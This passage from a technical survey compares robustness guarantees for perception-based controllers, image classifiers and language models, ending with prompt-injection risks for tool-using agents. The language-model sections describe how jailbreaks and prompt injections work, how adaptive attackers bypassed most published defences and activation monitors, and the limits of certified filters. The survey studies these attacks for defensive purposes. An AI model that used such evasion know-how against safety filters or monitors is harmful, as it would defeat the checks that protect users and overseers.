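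The condition SG < 1 is a form of the small-gain theorem, and Dean and colleagues show that on some plants it cannot be relaxed. They estimate S by taking many images around each training point, recording the steepest increase in error, and adding a margin for the positions between images. The number of images needed depends on the number of state variables, not the number of pixels. In tests with images from the driving simulator CARLA, standard controllers let the system drift away from the training data until perception failed, while the robust ones kept it close.

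An attacker can break this guarantee. The proof allows for disturbances that push the car, but it assumes that a given state always produces the same image. A sticker in view of the camera changes the image without moving the car, and the error can then exceed the bound even at a training point. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) uses a single error limit for a whole region and a controller that provably keeps the system inside that region. Its guarantee has the same weakness if the limit comes from unaltered images.

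### Bounds measured on ordinary images

In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) allow nonlinear plants and perception errors that are strongly biased in some places. They run the perception component at sampled states and fit a Gaussian process to its errors. For each new estimate, this statistical model gives a likely correction and a margin of uncertainty, which together define an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability. They then train a controller together with a barrier function whose condition has to hold for every state in the ellipsoid. Where training fails, they collect more samples, mostly near the edge of the safe region, because a rough estimate is good enough elsewhere.

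In CARLA, the car had to stay within 3.5 m of the centre of its lane. A controller that trusted the raw estimates failed in 61% of ten-second runs from difficult starting positions, and controllers trained with the ellipsoids failed less often. The guarantee is weaker than "certifiably" implies. Sun and colleagues note that the 95% applies to each state separately, not to a whole run, and they tested the barrier condition on samples instead of proving it with a verifier. In addition, the ellipsoids describe only errors on unattacked images, so an attacker can cause errors outside them.

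Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do cover whole runs. They assume that each estimated quantity is wrong by at most a fixed amount, but let the errors take any values within these limits at every moment. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, negative if x is itself a failure, and let V(x, t) be the smallest such distance that the worst errors can cause from time t onward. In small time steps Δt, the calculation works backward from the end of the run:

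V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and [min over e of V(x + f(x, π(x + e))Δt, t + Δt)]

Here e is the perception error, π is the controller and f is the plant's rate of change. If V is positive at the start, no allowed sequence of errors causes a failure. For a neural controller, the researchers use α,β-CROWN to bound all the actions that the errors could cause.

Lin and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and estimates its position and heading from a camera on its wing. They used simulated test images to set limits on the estimation errors. With limits that included 99.68% of the observed errors, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With limits that included 99.7%, the worst errors could drive it off the runway, although a controller with different gains remained safe. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.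 In a separate test with a rover, the verifier NNV produced an unsafe region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, because NNV's approximations accumulate from step to step. Their method stores V on a grid, so with 100 points per axis, each extra state variable multiplies the computation by 100.

The analysis covers errors with the worst possible timing, but the error limits for taxiing reflect only errors of ordinary size. Even without an attacker, 0.32% of the errors lay outside the verified limits. The proof does not cover an attacker who can make the perception network produce larger errors.

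### A perception bound that holds under attack

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained a bound that holds against any attack within a stated budget. They apply randomised smoothing to the perception component, which recognises the weather or the road surface. That condition determines the range of possible tyre grip and thus the car's safe speed. Because mistaking snow for sunshine could cause a crash, while the reverse only slows the car down, they list the safe answers for each condition. The certified radius uses Wu and colleagues' formula for single actions, but compares the most likely answer with the most likely unsafe one. An adaptive controller, which estimates the effect of the uncertain grip and compensates for it while driving, keeps the car stable for any grip in the predicted range.

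On CARLA images, an attack raised the researchers' measure of instability from 0 to 200 without smoothing and to about 6 with it. Since the measure was still above zero with smoothing, the guarantee evidently did not cover every attacked image. Some attacks may have exceeded the certified radius, or the smoothed classifier may have been wrong before the attack.

The certified radii ranged from 0.55 to 2.26 in the ℓ2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual with noise of this size, the largest radius allows an attacker to change about five values from one extreme to the other, far less than a visible sticker changes. The guarantee also covers only the estimate of grip. The researchers assume that the car's position and heading, which do not come from the camera, are correct.

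### Certifying actions by covering parts of the image

Vision-language-action models produce no separate position estimate for an engineer to bound, so *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies the actions themselves against printed patches and altered object textures. In each camera image, the attacker may make any change to one connected region that fits in a square P pixels wide. The region may move each time the model plans new actions.

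The defence covers parts of the image with square masks. If the masks are M pixels wide and start every s pixels, a patch begins at most s − 1 pixels after the start of some mask. That mask hides the whole patch if

P ≤ M − s + 1

For example, masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, can hide any patch up to 38 pixels wide. The defender does not know which mask covers the patch, so it tries them all. The model plans an action with one mask in place, then plans again with each possible second mask added. The robot may execute the first action only if all the others are roughly the same.

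Suppose there are three masks, A, B and C, and the patch lies under C. The defence accepts an action only if adding any second mask changes it by at most 0.4 cm. With A alone, the patch is visible and the model moves the arm 5.0 cm. Adding B gives 4.9 cm, but adding C hides the patch and gives 2.1 cm, so the defence rejects the 5.0 cm action. With C alone, the model moves the arm 2.0 cm. Adding A or B gives 2.2 or 1.9 cm, so the defence accepts the 2.0 cm action. In general, one of the masks hides the patch, so an accepted action is within the tolerance of an action that the attacker cannot influence.

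The tolerance has to allow for normal variation, because hiding the gripper changes the plan more than hiding a corner of the table. Lu and colleagues therefore run the model in unattacked episodes and record the 95th percentile of the disagreement for each pair of masks. They divide every later disagreement by this figure. A second set of clean episodes sets a common threshold τ for the result. Each episode gets the score

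max over plans, min over first masks, max over second masks of the relative disagreement

An episode's score is the lowest threshold at which the defence would accept at least one action every time the model plans. With n episodes, the threshold τ is set to the kth lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This procedure, called conformal prediction, ensures that a new clean episode under the same conditions passes with probability at least 1 − α. The researchers chose α = 0.5, so with 99 episodes τ would be the median score. A smaller α would let more episodes pass but would allow larger deviations.

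### What a certified run guarantees

A run is certified if the defence accepts an action every time the model plans. Every executed action is then within the tolerance of one that the same model would have planned in the same state with the patch hidden. This holds for any pattern on the patch. But each comparison uses the state the robot has already reached, so small deviations can add up and take the arm somewhere it would not have gone without the attack.

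Guaranteeing task success therefore also requires that every run whose actions all stay this close to patch-free plans completes the task. This condition assumes much of what an engineer would want to prove. Lu and colleagues support it with tests in which the models worked under random masks, but these tests cannot prove it for every possible run.

The certificate also depends on checks made during the run, so it cannot be promised beforehand. If no action passes, the robot executes the best candidate anyway and the run loses its certificate. An attacker within the size limit cannot cause a false certificate, but may be able to keep a run from being certified. If the first mask hides the patch, the attacker cannot influence any of the plans being compared. However, the calibration only ensures that some first mask passes, and that mask may leave the patch visible.

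The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks. "Certified" means that the robot succeeded and every plan passed:

| Model | Success under patch attack | Certified | Success under texture attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with pairs of masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| Pi0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
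| Pi0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The researchers measured the certified rates under the attacks they tried, so a different attack might lower them. The rates are also surprisingly high. With α = 0.5, about half of clean episodes should pass, and an attack should not make passing easier. Possible explanations are that the calibration set was small or unlike the test episodes, or that many episodes had the same score.

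On a real robot arm, Pi0.5 completed a pick-and-place task in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with one, and six of ten with the patch and the defence. Three of those last six successes were certified. With so few trials, the improvement from four successes to six could easily be due to chance.

### Patch size and computing cost

Certifying against larger patches lowered both the success rate and the certified rate, as did using larger masks, which hide more of the scene. Using more, smaller masks helped but requires more computation. With an 8 × 8 grid of masks, one of the settings tested, the algorithm must run the model at least 66 times to certify a single plan: once without masks, once with the first mask and 64 times with a second mask added. The worst case is 4,161 runs. If each run took 0.05 seconds and the runs were sequential, a plan would take between 3.3 seconds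 and about three and a half minutes. The algorithm usually avoids the worst case because it drops a first mask as soon as one comparison fails.

Defences without a certificate can be much faster. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds image regions that attract the model's attention for no reason connected with the robot's arm. It edits these regions and keeps the edits that draw attention away and leave the model reasonably certain of its next action. A decision took 0.55 seconds on average. With this defence, OpenVLA's success rate was 38% to 55% under four kinds of patch, compared with zero under the main attack without it. An attacker who knew the method could look for a patch that misleads the model without attracting its attention.

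### Attacks outside the guarantee

The size limit in CertVLA applies to the patch's size in the image, which grows as a camera approaches. One of the robot's cameras is on its wrist, and a patch 38 pixels wide becomes about 76 pixels wide when the distance halves. The patch that Fu and colleagues used in simulation covered 5% of the image, equivalent to a square 50 pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image, which is too large for the 38-pixel setting. Two small patches far apart would also defeat the masks, because no single mask could hide both.

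No mask can remove a change that affects the whole image, such as coloured light or a slight perturbation of every pixel. Masks also don't change the instruction, so if an attacker misspells it, the model's plans may all be for the same wrong task, and the defence could certify the run.

In scenes unlike the calibration data, such as an unfamiliar room, a certified action is still close to a patch-free plan, but that plan may be poor, and nothing guarantees how often clean runs will pass. Methods that use conformal prediction to bound the errors of a perception component or a plant model have the same difficulty. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives changes in traffic density and visibility as examples of what can make old calibration data unreliable. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that, even in an unchanged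 environment, vision errors are much larger near the edge of the camera's view than at its centre. A single error bound for the whole view therefore makes the robot too cautious most of the time, so the paper proposes calibrating different regions separately.

Changing the controller can also invalidate the calibration. If an engineer measures errors under one controller and uses them to design another, the new controller may take the plant to states where the errors are larger. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this problem for errors in a learned model of the plant. It updates the controller in stages and limits how much the error can grow between stages, so that the guarantee still holds after each update.

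## Comparison with image classifiers and language models

Most of the attacks and defences described so far began as methods for image classifiers. A controller's network, like a classifier, turns one list of numbers into another, so researchers could reuse many of the calculations unchanged. They had to change the parts that treat each input as a separate problem:

| Method | Use on a classifier | Change for a control loop |
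|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | Pushes one image towards a wrong label | The attacker also has to choose when to strike and plan for later states |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked images with their correct labels | Nobody has a list of correct actions, so the controller learns from its return under attack |
| Bound propagation | Bounds the score of each label | The bounds on the action have to pass through the plant's equations at every step |
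| Randomised smoothing | Assumes a perturbation chosen without knowledge of the noise | The proof has to cover an attacker who reacts to earlier noise |

A classifier's task is also easier to define under attack. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a small perturbation, so adversarial training can keep the original label. A controller has no such label, because an attack can change which policy is best. In the three-state example described earlier, the coin toss beats the usual best policy under attack, although it earns only half as much reward when there is no attack.

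### Robust accuracy of classifiers

Researchers report two kinds of figure for classifiers. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when a strong attack perturbs them. Certified accuracy is the share for which the label is correct and a proof rules out any successful attack within the budget. The table gives recent results for three standard sets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes:

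| Test set | Budget | Type of result | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack, or certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Attack | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Certificate | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | Attack | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | Certificate | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | Certificate | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Attack | 75.1% | 44.8% |
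| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Attack | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | Certificate | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | Certificate | 41.0% | 22.4% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the results under attack for the most robust model at each budget on RobustBench, a public ranking. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its newest models dated from 2024, so unlisted ones may do better.

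The ℓ2 certificates come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which builds networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With two classes, such a network can output a single number f(x) whose sign gives the label. A perturbation of ℓ2 size d changes f(x) by at most d, so if f(x) is 0.3, no perturbation smaller than 0.3 can change the label. *LipNeXt* uses orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged, to keep the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants from greatly overstating the network's true constant.

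Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate of this type takes a single run of the network, while smoothing takes thousands. This is why such certificates work for very large networks. Hu and colleagues' largest classifier has two billion parameters, whereas the controllers in the ARCH-COMP benchmarks have fewer than a thousand neurons. Larger networks also did better. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But that budget is small, just enough to change one colour value of one pixel from one extreme to the other if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

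On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack is 40 points higher than the certified accuracy. The gap comes mainly from training the certified network to be easy to bound, which leaves it with 52% accuracy on unattacked images. Loose proofs are not the direct cause, since the certified network in the table labels 35.7% of images correctly under attack, only 0.4 points more than the proof guarantees, according to *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

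These percentages do not translate directly into claims about a controller. If an attacker fails to change a controller's action on 75% of observations, independently at each step, ten consecutive actions will all stay the same in only 6% of cases. The harm also depends on the task, since most changed actions might be harmless in Pong, but a single one might cause a crash on a motorway.

### The cost in normal performance

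Bunzel also compared the ordinary accuracy of 184 robust classifiers with that of standard classifiers of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust ones were less accurate by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the weaker ℓ2 budget, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. A few were more accurate than their counterparts, by at most 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used only a similar architecture. Without them, the average losses are similar, at 4 to 14 points.

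Defences reduce normal performance less consistently in control than in image classification, and some improved it. The baselines probably explain part of the difference. Ordinary classifiers reach 95% or more on CIFAR-10, which leaves little room for a defence to help by accident, while ordinary PPO sometimes learns a task poorly.

Feedback may be another reason. A robust controller can also perform better when the designer's model contains errors, as in the cart-and-pole simulation by Lee, Zhang and colleagues. A classifier gets no similar benefit if its test and training images come from the same source. For linear plants, theory also explains why the performance lost to robustness varies. Bunzel's figures are averages over published models and do not explain why, with the ℓ2 budget, robustness reduces accuracy five times as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

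### Why certificates transfer poorly to text

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Most research on its robustness concerns two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model answer a request that the developer wanted it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in a document or web page that the model will read on a user's behalf.

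A small enough perturbation to an image leaves its correct label unchanged, and certificates for images rely on this. Text has no equivalent, because the usual measure of distance, the number of changed tokens, poorly reflects changes in meaning. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every token and preserve it. The attacker may also have no reason to keep the change small. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) notes that a user who wants a forbidden answer does not care whether the prompt looks strange.

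Failure is also harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. It is easy to check whether a classifier called a cat a dog, but whether a text is harmful depends on its content and purpose. Researchers often use another model to judge the outputs, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers can fool such judges too. Even a proof that a judge will approve every output would therefore not guarantee that every output is harmless.

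Size is a further obstacle. Language models have billions of parameters, far more than verifiers that split a network's input region can handle. The Lipschitz approach has reached that size for images, but Hu and colleagues left out attention, which most language models use to combine information from different tokens, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Smoothing works for any network but needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies of each input. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) considers this impractical for large vision-language and vision-language-action models, and studies how far the number of copies can be reduced.

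The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certificates are best suited to individual perception components, such as an image encoder, and hardly cover how a model follows instructions or generates text. Engineers who certify camera-based controllers for cars also bound the perception component's error separately, but they have equations for how that error affects the car.

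### Deleting tokens and checking again

Most existing certificates for language models concern filters that detect harmful prompts. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which protects against up to d tokens added at the end of a prompt. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

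The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt. If the filter recognises the original as harmful, the procedure must reject the attacked version, whatever the added tokens are. The certified detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on unattacked harmful prompts. This rate was 92% for a filter based on the language model Llama 2, tested on 520 prompts, and 100% for a small classifier trained for the purpose, tested on 120. With d = 20, the procedure accepted 97% of safe prompts when it used the Llama 2 filter and 98% when it used the classifier.

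The guarantee is easy to obtain on its own, since a filter that rejects everything would have a certified rate of 100%. The difficulty is to keep accepting safe prompts as the number of checks grows. The number depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 50 tokens, it is:

| Additions covered | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 |
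| Up to 6 tokens in any positions | About 18 million |
| Up to 20 tokens in any positions | More than 100 trillion |

If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 811 checks would reject 56% of safe prompts. The errors are evidently far from independent, because the small classifier still accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when it had to cover a block of up to 30 tokens. It had been trained on shortened versions of safe prompts. Covering up to six scattered tokens, however, took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

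The erase-and-check guarantee covers only added tokens, so it does not apply if an attacker rewords the request. It also covers only whether the prompt reaches the language model, not how the model answers.

### Smoothing over altered prompts

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a filter against an attacker who replaces tokens. In one version of their method, they hide each token with probability β and estimate the probability p that the filter flags the result. If an attacker replaces d tokens, this probability is still at least

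p − (1 − β^d)

After masking, the original and altered prompts are identical only if all d replaced tokens are hidden, which happens with probability β^d. In the worst case, the filter misses the altered prompt whenever at least one replaced token is visible. When Gaussian noise is added to images instead, any noisy copy of the original image could also have come from the altered one, so the guarantee weakens more gradually.

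Chen and colleagues reject a prompt if the estimated probability is at least 0.000046, or about one altered copy in 22,000. With β = 0.1, even a perfect filter can be certified against at most four replaced tokens, because β⁴ (0.0001) is above this threshold and β⁵ (0.00001) is below it. Raising β to 0.25 hides more tokens and extends the limit to seven, but also makes the request harder to recognise.

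For a filter based on GPT-4o, the average certificate covered two replaced tokens, whether the noise hid tokens or swapped them for random ones. The researchers used a million copies of each of 50 prompts. The result also depends on the very low threshold. Raising it to 0.1 reduced the average certificate to zero in the configurations they tried. They chose the threshold by testing ordinary prompts but did not estimate the false alarm rate independently.

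A certificate for two tokens is close to the most that these short prompts allow. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone would have to remove about three tokens, on average, to make a request harmless, and a filter would be wrong to flag it after that. When they repeated each request five times, this limit rose to about 15 tokens, but the certificates covered only about seven.

*CluCERT* (2025) also reports that hiding random words destroys grammar and meaning, so the resulting certificates do not help against attacks that preserve meaning. It instead calculates its certificate on text filtered to keep the core content. Such methods bring the attack budget closer to a limit on changes in meaning, but they need another model or rule to identify the essential content.

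### Attackers who adapt to a defence

Without strong certificates, developers rely on tests, many of which have been too weak. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of these defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who adapted to each defence and had plenty of computation succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences included special instructions to the model, training on known attacks, and separate detectors. One detector did somewhat better than the others but still let 71% of attacks through.

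Chen and colleagues measured the effect of adapting an attack to the defence by testing four deterministic defences on Llama-3-8B with 50 harmful prompts. The model refused 98% to 100% of the prompts when the attacker prepared the attack on an undefended copy, but none when the attacker prepared it on the defended system.

Randomised defences kept refusal rates of 64% to 82% on the same model. Chen and colleagues think these figures are much too high, because the attacker could add only 20 tokens and randomness makes attacks hard to find without making the model safe. The same problem has arisen in research on smoothed controllers.

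For image classifiers, standard algorithms that need little computation find attacks much more reliably than people do. Nasr and colleagues found that people did better against language models. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while more than 500 human participants together succeeded in all of them. A language model defence that withstands automated attacks has therefore passed a weaker test than a classifier that withstands AutoAttack. Controllers fall in between, because automated methods find strong attacks on them, but testers have to train new attackers for each controller.

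*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes testing against attackers who adapt to the defence as a prerequisite for any credible claim about a language model's safety. It also reviews defences that monitor a model's internal activity instead of its text, and reports that attackers who optimised against these defences bypassed them too.

### Model size and extra computation

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied several families of language models on classification tasks and found that size alone did not consistently make them more robust. Larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but more computation. For every model studied, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did. The trend across sizes suggested that defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but this is an extrapolation.

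Extra computation at inference has given better results. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer before answering. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero without adversarial training, although there were important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the training data, and therefore gives the most benefit to models that are already robust.

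Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, but only when the reasoning was hidden. When attackers had access to the intermediate steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust, possibly because each step gives the attacker another chance. If each of 1,000 steps independently had a 0.1% chance of containing something an attacker could use, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

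All these models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the size of the effects may have changed. KataGo has lost even with very extensive search, which is another reason to be cautious about relying on extra computation.

### Text generation as a controlled system

Some researchers have taken ideas from control theory to language models. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the language model as the plant and whoever writes the prompt as the controller. The state is all the text so far. At each step, either the controller adds a token of its choice or the model adds one:

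x(t+1) = x(t) followed by u(t), or x(t) followed by a token drawn from the model

Unlike a robot's state, a language model's state grows with every step, and the controller and the plant never act at the same time. The reachable set contains every output that some prompt can produce from a given starting text.

Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next output. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages from Wikipedia. They succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens. When they picked targets from the whole vocabulary, they succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b. A prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely outputs the most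 likely. An output's low probability in ordinary use therefore doesn't show that an attacker can't produce it.

A search for prompts proves that some of a language model's outputs are reachable, but it doesn't establish whether the others are. Reachable-set calculations for control loops instead prove that some states are unreachable.

The paper also proves a result of the kind needed for safety, but only for a single attention layer, not for a whole model or an answer of many tokens. The layer's output depends on both the fixed text and the k tokens that the controller adds. If the fixed text's contribution contains a component unrelated to the target that is larger than kγ, no choice of k tokens can cancel it, so the target is unreachable. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the largest allowed size of the added tokens' representations. Because the limit rises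 in proportion to k, the theorem rules out fewer targets as the controller adds more tokens.

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) had already defined controllability for language models, but only over "meaningful sentences". Bhargava and colleagues object that this excludes nonsense, which attackers can use. A guarantee restricted to meaningful input would not cover such attacks, just as a perception error bound measured only on ordinary images does not cover adversarial ones.

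### Barrier functions and reachability inside a model

*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to a language model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes internally for each token. A classifier trained to recognise unsafe hidden states defines the boundary, and the method steers the hidden state to keep it on the safe side. A barrier function proves safety for a robot because the engineer knows which positions are dangerous, whereas here the boundary is a trained network's estimate. Proving that the hidden state never crosses it would not rule out a harmful answer from a state that the classifier misclassifies as safe, and attackers have found such states for other defences that monitor internal activity.

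Reachability analysis has similar requirements. The calculation for the taxiing aircraft searched for the worst perception errors. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a version for robots that searches for the best actions instead, so V(s) is negative only if no sequence of actions from state s can avoid a failure. A safety filter lets the ordinary controller act while V is positive and takes over when V is about to become negative.

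To do the same for a language model, an engineer would need a function that recognises harmful text and a way to calculate V over all possible states. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) notes that the computation required by the classical method grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A language model's hidden state can have thousands of variables, and a grid with ten points for each of 4,000 variables would have 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ points. A learned approximation of V would avoid the grid but would not prove anything by itself.

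### Agents that use tools

A language model that just answers questions can cause harm only through its reader. A language-model agent that sends emails, edits files or runs programs acts on the world directly, and the results of its actions feed into its next input. This is a full control loop, with the language model as the controller. Bhargava and colleagues leave such systems to future work.

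Prompt injection in this setting is more like an attack by a hostile opponent than a false sensor reading. An attacker's email really contains the attacker's words, just as the adversarial blocker really lay on the ground. On a benchmark for tool-using agents, Nasr and colleagues retested three defences that had let only 1% or 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeed. Attackers who adapted to these defences succeeded at least 95% of the time. Some of the resulting actions, such as sending a confidential file, cannot be undone, like the step off the cliff in the earlier example.

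The roles of plant, state, disturbance and safe set differ between the three kinds of system:

| Role | Robot or car | Text generation | Tool-using agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Trained network | Writer of the prompt, or a steering method | Language model |
| Plant | Machine with known or estimated equations | Language model | Files, accounts, websites and people |
| State | Positions and speeds | Text so far, or hidden states | Contents of all these systems |
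| Disturbance set | Errors up to a stated size | Any text an attacker can add | Any text an outsider can place where the agent reads |
| Safe set | For example, positions inside the lane | No agreed definition, so a trained classifier often replaces it | Partly definable, for example "no payment above a limit" |

### Whether control theory can provide guarantees

Control theory has long made cruise control and aircraft navigation dependable, and Bhargava and colleagues hope to extend such guarantees to language models used in healthcare, finance and emergency services. Control engineers can also combine components with known properties into a system that behaves predictably, which would help anyone who builds a system from several language models.

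One objection to the guarantees for learning-based control is that they depend on a plant model and a bound on the disturbance. Nasr and colleagues compare defending language models to computer security, where experts tailor attacks to each system. They contrast this with research on adversarial images, which had clear definitions and strong standard attacks. None of the 12 defences they tested came close to withstanding every attack. The certificates by Chen and colleagues cover about two tokens.

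For text generation, a developer does in a sense have a plant model, because the plant is the language model and the developer has all its weights. The developer therefore knows the plant more precisely than any engineer knows a car, but nobody can calculate useful bounds on what it will do over many steps. The missing bound on the disturbance is a more basic gap, because it depends on what attackers can do and not on better algorithms. CertVLA has such a bound because a printed patch covers a limited part of an image, but an attacker's document can be as long as the model can read.

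Limiting the actions of a tool-using agent can partly avoid both gaps. The earlier example of a controller with capped output showed that such a limit can keep the state within bounds whatever the controller observes. A bank could let an agent make at most ten payments a day of at most £50 each. If separate software enforces these limits and the agent cannot change them, no prompt injection can cost the customer more than £500 a day through these payments. This guarantee does not require bounding the attacker's text or analysing the language model. However, it covers only harms that simple rules can describe, and a limit on payments would not stop the agent from emailing the customer's bank statements to a stranger.
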